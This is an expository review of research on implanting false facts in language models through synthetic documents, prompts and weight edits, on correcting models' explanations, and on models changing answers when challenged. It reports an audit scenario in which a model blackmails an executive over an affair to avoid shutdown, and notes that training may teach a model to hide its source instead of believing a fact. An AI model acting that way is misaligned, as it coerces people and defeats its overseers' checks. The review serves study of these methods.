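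Researchers trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world, where a person's birthplace makes a particular citizenship likely but not certain. This let them calculate how far each probability should move after an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones, so ambiguity about the correct answers doesn't explain all the failures.

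The brunch message has the same ambiguity. Banter can be offensive, so a model that fully believed the new definition might still flag the message. The user should decide before the test what the label ought to be if the definition were true. Implanting a fuller account would also help, for example that friends throw shade affectionately and nobody takes offence.

### Three ways to implant a fact

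Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took this approach. They described each false fact in several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. They then measured what they call belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility, mostly on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights:

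| Grade | Example | What the model knows already |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
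| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

They compared three methods:

- *Prompting.* Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *AlphaEdit.* This weight editor changes one association at a time, so the researchers split each story into many single-sentence edits.
- *Synthetic document finetuning.* A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that treat the fact as true. The researchers trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

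One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The table shows how the tests applied to it, and how each method did across the 24 facts in general:

| Test | With the cake fact | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact |
| Indirect consequence | Describe heat safety in a commercial bakery | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact |
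| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer from first principles, after a warning about false training | Often abandons it | Fails | Mostly keeps it |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F | Often abandons it | Fails | Mostly keeps it |
| Debate | Defend the answer over four turns against another model | Often abandons it | Fails | Mostly keeps it |

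A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The scores exclude answers that did not clearly fit either.

Prompting and synthetic documents looked equally good on the first three tests and differed only under pressure. Models trained on the documents often argued back and cited supporting details from the invented story, while prompted models tended to return to what they had known before. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues told a model outright to pretend that the fact was true. It also did well on plain questions but badly when they asked it to examine its own reasoning.

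AlphaEdit did poorly partly because it links a short subject to a short object, and the claims in these stories were longer. A typical one was that an abortion amendment in Kansas had passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. Shortening such sentences left the model unable to connect the separate edits into one story, while keeping the context added words that interfered with the edit. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The earlier portability scores are a fairer guide to simple changes, such as replacing one city with another, but those were low too.

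Direct questions are a poor test of whether a model believes a fact, even when the model learned it from synthetic documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of a single description of a fact, the models answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in indirect tasks.

### Facts too implausible to implant

Synthetic documents worked much less reliably for egregiously false facts. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model "believed" the law depended on the question, so a user who tested it only on physics problems would have wrongly concluded that it did.

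The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well how deeply the model would believe it after editing, explaining around 60% of the variation on most tests. A user can measure this probability before any training.

The researchers added a statement to the top of every document that its content was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Surprisingly, this weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little difference to belief in the plausible ones. But when they trained a model on conversations in which its instructions were to pretend that the fact was true, it seems to have learned only to pretend, because it no longer believed the fact once those instructions were gone.

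More reasoning didn't undo the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in a Qwen reasoning model and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended at 450°F. The researchers point out that current models may not have been trained to question their own beliefs, so future ones could behave differently.

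### Looking for belief inside the model

A model could also act as if a fact were true while its internal states mark the fact as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe takes the activation vector $h$ at the end of a statement and computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied the probe to the implanted facts. Whether the facts had been implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, again with the exception of egregious facts.

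But the prompted models passed this test and then abandoned their answers under pressure. So when such a probe classifies a fact as true, that doesn't predict that the model will stick to it when challenged. The probe may respond to whether a statement fits the current context, which a persuasive prompt can change.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and also included 20 topics it had learned normally. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the last, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed only falsehoods from synthetic documents in the two most plausible grades: all the facts dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before it.

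The probe may have caught these facts by detecting a trace of the synthetic documents' style rather than the model's disbelief. Those documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. Passing the strict test is therefore good evidence that the model stores a fact like ordinary knowledge, but failing it is weaker evidence that the model disbelieves the fact.

Training on the documents affects more than the model's belief. One set described strong trial results for a drug against ALS, a nerve disease. Models trained on such documents sometimes mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a fixed marker reduced this but did not eliminate it. A classifier trained on 40,000 documents about shade might treat the brunch message differently just because the phrase has become more prominent.

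### One model that accepts any fact

Training a new model for every "what if" question is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever fact a user placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on the same kind of synthetic documents, covering thousands of different facts, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. The model learned to continue as if the tagged fact were true. They then tested it on tagged facts it had not seen in training.

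An ordinary model's responses often follow a fact in the prompt but cite the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted a response as belief only if it followed the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen model with 8 billion weights. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, an increase of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in facts beyond 100.

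The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

Some test questions also let a model follow a fact without believing it. One tag stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question asked how many years passed between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account". The answer 11 counted as belief, but a model that accepted the premise only for the sake of the question would also answer 11.

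The difference was clearer when users challenged the models' answers. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Models trained on documents about one specific fact kept asserting it more often.

The larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, answered in line with the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without mentioning the source at most 20% of the time. In most cases, it was evidently following the tag.

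### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate on several tests, matching single-fact training on some. But the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the higher scores are harder to interpret.

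A model that keeps quiet about the tag might believe the fact, or it might be following the tag silently. Suppose that half of all cases are of each kind, that a believing model stays quiet 90% of the time, and that a merely obedient one stays quiet 20% of the time. Silence then makes belief quite likely:

$$P(\text{believes}\mid\text{quiet}) = \frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9 + 0.5\times0.2} \approx 0.82$$

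Suppose that training teaches the obedient model to stay quiet 90% of the time too. The same calculation then gives 0.5, the probability we started with. The model's silence is no longer evidence of whether it believes the fact, even though the measured belief rate has gone up.

Something like this happened in one of Sutradhar and Roger's early runs, which used a higher learning rate. The model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0, because a model that doesn't write out its reasons can't mention the tag. For the final version, they added ordinary tasks that rewarded the model for answering as the original model would, and measured belief with kinds of questions not used in training. They still caution that the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more than before.

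A more trustworthy measure, which played no part in the reward, is how often words such as "false" or "wrong" are among the top ten when a tool translates activations in the middle layers into words. Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so it showed almost no sign of rejecting the false facts.

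However, the count also fell for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3 in the trained ones. Training seems to have made the models generally less likely to flag falsehoods in their prompts, so the low count for tagged facts is weaker evidence that the models believe them. Refitting the tool to each trained model gave the same results, so a change in how the models represent words probably doesn't explain the drop.

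### First trials in audits

Researchers would like to use such a model in audits for harmful behaviour. A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, and a tag marking the situation as real could remove that suspicion.

Sutradhar and Roger tried this with a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. With no added fact, the larger Qwen model, after both stages of training, used the affair as blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When they added a statement that the situation was real, the count was 8 of 120 with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the ordinary instructions and 20 with it in the user's message. None of these is a clear change from the runs with no added fact.

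The tag did no better at giving the model a goal. The model resorted to blackmail in 23 of 60 runs when an instruction to put results before ethics was in the ordinary instructions, 14 of 60 when it was in the tag, and 11 of 60 when it was absent.

These trials provide little evidence about whether believing a situation is real affects blackmail. The model initially mentioned that it might be in a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. It was also the size of model that mostly followed the tag. Training had already reduced blackmail from 121 of 240 runs to 33 of 240, so an auditor could not use the trained model's behaviour to judge how the original model behaves.

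Training on a single fact has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were. The average was 34% for models trained on documents about one false fact, and 12% for the model with the tag. Their confidence in real things hardly changed. If a model becomes more credulous about everything, a new answer may not be due to the particular fact someone implanted.

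### What each method lets a user infer

For the brunch message, the user wants to know what the classifier would do if it believed that throwing shade was affectionate banter. The four methods support different conclusions:

| Method | If the label changes | If the label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the definition in the prompt | The model can use the definition when someone supplies it, but may just be going along with it | The supplied definition wasn't enough to change the label; what the model learned in training may still matter |
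| ROME or AlphaEdit | Something that the edit altered affects the label, if control edits leave it alone | Very little, since these edits seldom reach related questions |
| Synthetic documents | The learned meaning probably affects the label, if the model passes tests of belief and a control model keeps the old label | The learned meaning probably doesn't decide the label, if the model passes the same tests |
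| A fact in a tag | The idea is worth testing with synthetic documents | Little, unless the model also defends the fact under challenge |

The tests of belief have to come before the label is checked, and they must not include the label. Otherwise, a user could take an unchanged label as proof that the implant had failed and keep training until the label changed. The tests might ask the model to write a scene in which friends throw shade, or to explain why someone at the brunch laughed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that synthetic documents sometimes implant a belief and sometimes don't, so researchers need to check each fact they use.

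A good control for synthetic documents is a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of documents that define "throwing shade" as abuse instead of banter. Training exposes both copies to the phrase many times and may make both more credulous. If only the copy trained on the "banter" definition lets the message through, neither effect can explain the difference.

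## Correcting a model's explanations

A user who asks why the classifier flagged the brunch message might see "shade" highlighted and object that the word is friendly here. The user is then correcting the explanation rather than a label or a fact. Several systems use such corrections to change the model's behaviour, and what the user can learn from the result depends on how the system applies the correction.

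### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction, the number of messages in each folder, and the classifier's confidence. Users can add words to the classifier's list, remove words from it, or drag a bar to change how much a word counts. Arrows then show which predictions became more or less confident, and an undo button reverses any change to the words.

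The classifier is a simple one called naive Bayes. It estimates how common each word is in each class and multiplies these estimates together. For a word $w$ and a class $c$, the estimate is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x \left(p_{xc} + F_{xc}\right)}$$

where $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in the training messages of that class, $p_{wc}$ is an extra count that is normally 1, and the sum covers every word $x$ on the list. Dragging a bar changes $p_{wc}$.

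Suppose such a classifier has a list of 100 words and sorts messages into "offensive" and "harmless". The training messages in each class contain 100 words in total, and "shade" occurs three times in the offensive ones and never in the harmless ones. The estimated probabilities of "shade" in the two classes are 4/200 and 1/200, so the word multiplies the odds of "offensive" by four. If the user raises the extra count for "harmless" from 1 to 4, the second estimate becomes 4/203, and the word multiplies the odds by only 1.015.

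Here the explanation consists of the same numbers that produce the prediction, so correcting the explanation necessarily changes the prediction. This is not true of the highlights and written reasons that people see for neural networks.

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier began with ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations.

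Afterwards, participants saw three messages on new topics, which a classifier had supposedly learned from. They predicted how the classifier would sort 12 more messages and gave their reasons. The researchers scored only the reasons, because the predictions could have been guesses. Users of the full version averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52% higher than the others' average of 10.4.

Most of the gain came from words that the classifier had learned to use even though they had no obvious link to a topic. Users of the full version scored 6.8 out of 8 on these, against 2.8 for the other users. But only the full version's users had a list of the classifier's important words, like the one in EluciDebug, during the test. They could have found many of the answers there, so the 52% partly measures how well people can read such a list. They scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, which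 EluciDebug had explained but the list didn't show.

The study also can't show whether people learn more from correcting explanations than from just reading them, because the comparison group could neither read nor correct them. A third group that saw the explanations but could only label messages would have helped answer this.

The corrections improved the classifiers efficiently. Users of the full version labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the other group, and ended with more accurate classifiers (an F1 of 0.85 against 0.77). When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list, the group with more labels scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. People who understood their classifier better tended to have a more accurate one, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28.

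### Switching off parts of a neural network

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off some of the features that a neural network has learned, since the network has no list of word counts for them to adjust. The networks used in the paper were convolutional, an older design than the transformer, and each had 30 features that responded to short phrases.

FIND shows each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most. People say which class the cloud seems relevant to, if any. If most of them disagree with how the network uses the feature, FIND disables it. The network computes its class probabilities as

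$$p = \text{softmax}\left((W \odot Q)f + b\right)$$

where $f$ holds the 30 feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the last layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. $Q$ is a mask that starts as all ones. Disabling a feature sets its column of $Q$ to zero. FIND then retrains the last layer on the original data and leaves the features themselves unchanged.

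The first experiment tested whether the clouds were good explanations. Crowdworkers rated how well each cloud fitted the class that its feature supported, and the researchers disabled the features in groups of ten, sorted by rating. On restaurant reviews, disabling the best-rated group hurt performance most, and disabling the worst-rated group slightly improved it. The clouds had therefore given people information about what the features did. On product reviews, disabling even the worst-rated group slightly hurt performance.

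In the second experiment, the networks had learned gender bias from their training data. One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. FIND disabled about 11 features on average, based on the crowdworkers' answers. Two measures of how unequal the errors were between the sexes fell, one from 0.250 to 0.163 and the other from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure made a detector of abusive language *more* biased. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The crowdworkers had left these on because they looked relevant to abuse, so each of their corrections could be sensible even though the overall result was bad. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average, bias fell on most measures, but the network also became less accurate.

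The third experiment tested whether corrections improve a network's performance on unfamiliar text. A network trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned to use the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 features lowered its F1 on newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on religious and atheist web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

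Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how the networks changed, but not whether the crowdworkers could predict the networks' behaviour any better. Someone using FIND to probe a model should also look at its answers before the last layer is retrained, because retraining changes how the network uses all the other features, not just the chosen ones. Size is also an obstacle, since one person would take a long time to review the 768 features in BERT's final layer.

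### Training a model to change its highlights

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, work with the more familiar kind of explanation, highlighted words. Their tool, XMD, is the one that *CoXQL* suggests as a basis for commands such as `learn`. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a trained classifier and its training data.
2. XMD highlights the words that most influenced each prediction. It can also rank words by their average influence over all the texts.
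3. The user clicks on a word and chooses "remove" if the model shouldn't rely on it, or "add" if it should rely on it more.
4. XMD retrains the model so that its highlights match these choices, and the user can download the result.

In one example, a model correctly labels a hateful sentence about Muslims but highlights "muslims" as a reason. The user removes the word, so that the model will stop treating any mention of Muslims as a sign of hate.

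The retraining minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{ER}}, \qquad L_{\text{ER}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left(\phi(w_i) - t_i\right)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong labels. The second is a penalty on the set $M$ of words the user marked, where $\phi(w_i)$ is the word's current importance score and the target $t_i$ is 0 for "remove" and 1 for "add". If the user marked "muslims" for removal and its score is 0.8, it contributes 0.64 to the sum. If retraining lowers the score to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.04. XMD can use the absolute difference instead of the square.

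Lee and colleagues tested corrections to single texts on a classifier trained on movie-review sentences. These are its accuracies on that dataset and on three others:

| | Original dataset | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Longer movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| After, squared penalty | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| After, absolute penalty | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

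The largest gain is 12.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 18%. Removing the names of social groups from a hate-speech classifier's reasons worked less well. Across six versions of the method and three unfamiliar datasets, accuracy rose in ten cases and fell in eight.

The researchers simulated the feedback for these tests, using highlights that people had already made for the movie reviews and a ready-made list of group names. The only people who took part were two graduate students, who marked 50 texts in a timing test. They took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 seconds with ordinary annotation.

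XMD also has a weakness as a way to probe a model. Its penalty acts on the importance scores, so retraining could lower a word's score without making the model rely on it less. Suppose a tool measures importance by the slope of the model's output, and one word alone raises the probability of "hate" from 0.5 to 0.999. The curve is almost flat at 0.999, so the slope is close to zero and the word looks unimportant. XMD can use integrated gradients, a method designed to avoid this fault, but no highlighting method perfectly measures what a model uses. The better results on unfamiliar reviews suggest that the sentiment classifier did change how it used words. A direct test would be to replace the marked words in new texts and measure how far the probability moves.

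An explanation can improve without any change to the model that produced it. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) worked with a model that draws a graph of causes and effects to explain how new evidence bears on a claim. Its graphs often repeated the same event. They trained a second model to redraw the graphs in response to automatic, rule-generated feedback about these repetitions. The share of graphs with repetitions fell from 73% to 48%. When they gave the corrected graphs to a separate classifier as extra input, the classifier's accuracy rose by at least 1.2 points. The corrected graphs were evidently more useful, but their improvement isn't evidence of a change in the first model, which stayed the same.

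### Who gave the feedback

XMD's reliance on simulated feedback is not unusual. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 earlier studies in which people were meant to fix text models by responding to explanations. Ten used feedback from real people, four simulated it, and one didn't report the source. Only two of the 15 worked with pretrained language models such as BERT. All 15 used English data, and most dealt with text classification.

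Simulated users are more reliable than real ones. The survey reports that people tend to correct the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest. People without technical training are poor at adjusting numerical weights. Many of the faults in these studies were also easy to find, such as a classifier's reliance on punctuation, so the results may overstate how well the methods would work on subtler faults.

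Most of the studies judged success by whether the model improved, not by whether people understood it better. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend checking, at least roughly, that explanations give people an accurate idea of how the model works before asking them to correct it.

### Corrections kept in a memory

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) let users correct explanations in words, without changing the model's weights. Their system, TeachMe, answers science questions with a short chain of reasoning and stores users' corrections in a memory.

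In one exchange, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user points out that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, this time on the grounds that magnets can attract copper. The user marks that statement as false, and TeachMe changes its answer to no. TeachMe stores both corrections in its memory. When the user later asks about a copper pan, it retrieves the fact that magnets cannot attract copper and answers correctly.

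The first correction didn't change the answer, but it revealed a second false statement that led to the same conclusion. A user who had stopped there might have decided that the explanation was unrelated to the answer.

TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the new question. For each possible answer, it builds one chain of reasoning from each of these sentences and one without a given starting sentence. With four possible answers, that makes up to 24 chains. TeachMe queries the model on whether each statement in a chain is true, discards chains that fail, and gives the answer whose chain scores highest.

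Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one dataset and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. Supplying facts only for the training questions TeachMe got wrong, about 30% of them, worked almost as well as supplying facts for all of them.

They then asked eight colleagues to correct TeachMe on five questions, each based on a different scientific fact. This took an average of 19 minutes. On 26 other questions about the same five facts, average accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had chosen facts that TeachMe struggled with, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

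Across the eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In about 20% of the improvements that the researchers examined, the new reasoning was bad and TeachMe was right by luck. One of the seven new errors was on a question about which animal uses gills to breathe in water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but then it retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, which shifted the scores just enough to make "penguins" the top answer.

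TeachMe picks its answer by comparing explanations, so correcting an explanation is likely to affect the answer. But adding an irrelevant sentence can affect it too, so anyone testing whether a particular false statement caused a mistake should also try adding an unrelated true one. If the answer changes just as readily, the false statement may not have mattered.

A correction may have no effect on a new question because the system did not retrieve it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined a sample of 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after simulated teaching. In 27 cases the right fact was in the memory but the search missed it, and in another 12 the fact was not in the memory.

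### Corrections that spread too far

The penguin error came from a correction that influenced an unrelated question. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for general instructions, such as not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A model given that feedback may stop using emojis altogether.

Their method turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of training prompts. If the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code alone, they might include:

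- *Prompts where it applies:* "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- *Similar prompts where it doesn't:* "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?"
- *Unrelated prompts:* "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

For the first set, the model writes its usual answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. Training by direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the revised answer more likely relative to the original. For the other two sets, ordinary finetuning trains the model to keep giving its original answers:

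$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar})$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training protects the original behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tried 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum, and how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same, with 0 as the ideal:

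| Method | Improvement where it applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| The full method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Even when prompted to apply the feedback only where relevant, the model changed many other answers. GPT-4 judged most of these responses, and Mistral-7B is now an old, small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current assistants.

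The similar prompts are the most useful part of this design for someone probing a model. After telling a classifier that "shade" is affectionate in the brunch message, a user could test two other messages containing the word, one a sincere insult and the other about sitting in the shade of a tree. If the insult now passes too, the model has probably learned to ignore the word instead of learning when it is friendly.

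### Using interventions to find the cause

People also correct AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, by stepping in when something goes wrong. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used such interventions to look for the part of a model's computation that had failed.

They studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, if a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and there is only one such draft, the agent asks which one. Each test request was paired with an identically worded request that was truly ambiguous because the workspace contained different items. A program with fixed rules stood in for the human supervisor and marked the needless questions. Two human annotators later agreed closely with its classifications.

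The marks served as labels for training a probe, which found a direction $d$ in the residual stream that separated cases where the model was about to ask from cases where it was about to act. The researchers then changed the activation vector $h$ along this direction only:

$$h' = h + (c - d \cdot h)\,d$$

This sets the vector's position along $d$ to a chosen value $c$. Suppose the average position is 4 before a question and 1 before an action. The milder version of the test sets $c$ to 1, and the stronger version sets it to −2, which is another 3 in the same direction.

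The stronger version turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Changes along random directions had almost no effect, but the researchers tried those only at the milder setting, so the fairer comparison is with the milder change along $d$. That change worked in 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth. These five were the only ones of 13 candidate models that showed both kinds of behaviour and kept to the required format.

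A second probe measured whether the model internally represented the request as ambiguous. In four of the five models, it correctly indicated a clear request even when the model was about to ask a needless question. The researchers changed this representation in two models, and the decision whether to ask hardly ever changed. If such an agent explained that it had asked because the request was unclear, the obvious correction, telling it that the request was clear, would address something the model had already represented correctly. In the fifth model, Phi-4, needless questions did go with greater internal uncertainty.

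Telling one of the four, a Qwen model, not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions in all three runs. Changing the model's activations when the two probes disagreed reduced total failures per 200 tasks from between 86 and 95 to between 16 and 24.

Making the correction permanent was harder. Zavattari and colleagues trained only the layers around the place they had found, and compared this with training every layer on the same corrections. Targeted training worked better for Qwen, but it failed outright in three other models and passed in only one of three runs with Phi-4. The researchers wrote down two rules in advance for predicting where it would work, and both were wrong. As with ROME, finding where a change affects behaviour did not show the best place to edit the weights.

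The researchers had originally planned to study a different fault, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. This happened in 45% to 67% of cases because the agents couldn't see what they had asked. Once the software included the agent's first question in later prompts, the fault disappeared in both models the researchers retested. Causes like this are worth ruling out before looking for a fault in the weights.

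### What a correction can show

If correcting a model's explanation changes its later answers, the explanation was probably related to how the model reached its answers. If the later answers stay the same, the explanation may have been unrelated. Both inferences need checks, because the model may not take in the correction, may apply it too broadly, or may change only its explanation.

Suppose the classifier highlights "shade" in the brunch message, and a user marks the word as a wrong reason and retrains the model with XMD. The user can also replace "threw so much shade" with "told so many jokes" in new messages, and see how far the probability of "offensive" moves in the model before and after retraining. The highlight and this replacement test may give different results:

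| Highlight on "shade" after retraining | Effect of replacing the phrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | Shrinks | The model relies on the phrase less |
| Fades | Stays the same | Retraining changed the highlight but not the reliance |
| Stays | Shrinks | The highlight is a poor guide to what the model uses |
| Stays | Stays the same | The correction had little effect, perhaps because the penalty was too weak |

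The user should also retrain a second copy after marking a word the model did not highlight, such as "brunch". If the answers change just as much, the highlight on "shade" did not identify a word with special influence on the answers.

Retraining can also show what the model does when it can no longer rely on the phrase, which the replacement test alone cannot. The model might let the message through, or it might flag the message because of "drag" instead, much as TeachMe produced a second reason for its wrong answer about the penny.

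### Trust after giving feedback

Giving feedback can also change how people feel about a model, but the evidence conflicts. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their impression of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that explanations of a poor model reduced trust, but trust recovered when people could give feedback.

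These results may be compatible. Having to look for mistakes could make a system seem worse to people who had no complaint about it, while people who have already seen its faults may be relieved that they can do something about them. The survey calls the evidence inconclusive.

Lower trust is sometimes justified, such as when someone discovers that a classifier relies on group names. The finding by Honeycutt and colleagues is more worrying because people's impressions of accuracy fell even when the system had improved. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to the effect of their own corrections.

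Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't respond to them. Some participants expected the model to improve after the session even if they had given no feedback.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that developers or experts, rather than ordinary users, should usually give the feedback. Where users' feedback is essential, they suggest that one way to preserve trust is to collect it without revealing that the explanations come from the system in use. That might work for maintenance, but it would defeat the purpose of a session meant to teach users about that system. They also advise showing people what changed after each correction, which suits such a session much better. The display should include messages the user didn't correct, so that any new mistakes are visible as well as the improvements.

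## Telling a model that its answer is wrong

The simplest feedback is the question "Are you sure?", which doesn't mention an explanation. Asking it adds a few words to the conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the answer changes more often than it would have without the question, the question caused the additional changes. The test therefore measures how strongly a user's objection influences the model compared with its own earlier answer.

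### The FlipFlop experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 such conversations with ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model did up to seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. Laban and colleagues left out tasks on which a model did barely better than guessing. After the model's first answer, a simulated user sent one of five challenges. If the reply didn't clearly confirm or change the answer, the user asked for a final answer.

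The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They changed 21% of their correct answers when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", but 54% when the wording was "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. Accuracy still fell, because a model that is usually right has many more correct answers than wrong ones to change.

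### The arithmetic of changed answers

Let $A$ be the initial accuracy, $f_c$ the share of correct answers that the model changes, and $f_w$ the share of wrong answers that it changes. Only some of the changed wrong answers become right, and $r$ is that share. Accuracy after the challenge is

$$A' = A(1-f_c) + (1-A)\,f_w\,r$$

Suppose $A = 0.8$, $f_c = 0.3$, $f_w = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$. Then

$$A' = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$$

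Out of 100 questions, the model loses 24 of its 80 correct answers and fixes only six of its 20 wrong ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out when a challenge helps. In the notation above, accuracy rises only if

$$A < \frac{f_w r}{f_w r + f_c}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. A model that started at 40% accuracy and reacted the same way would improve to 46%. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of deference by itself, because it also depends on the model's starting accuracy.

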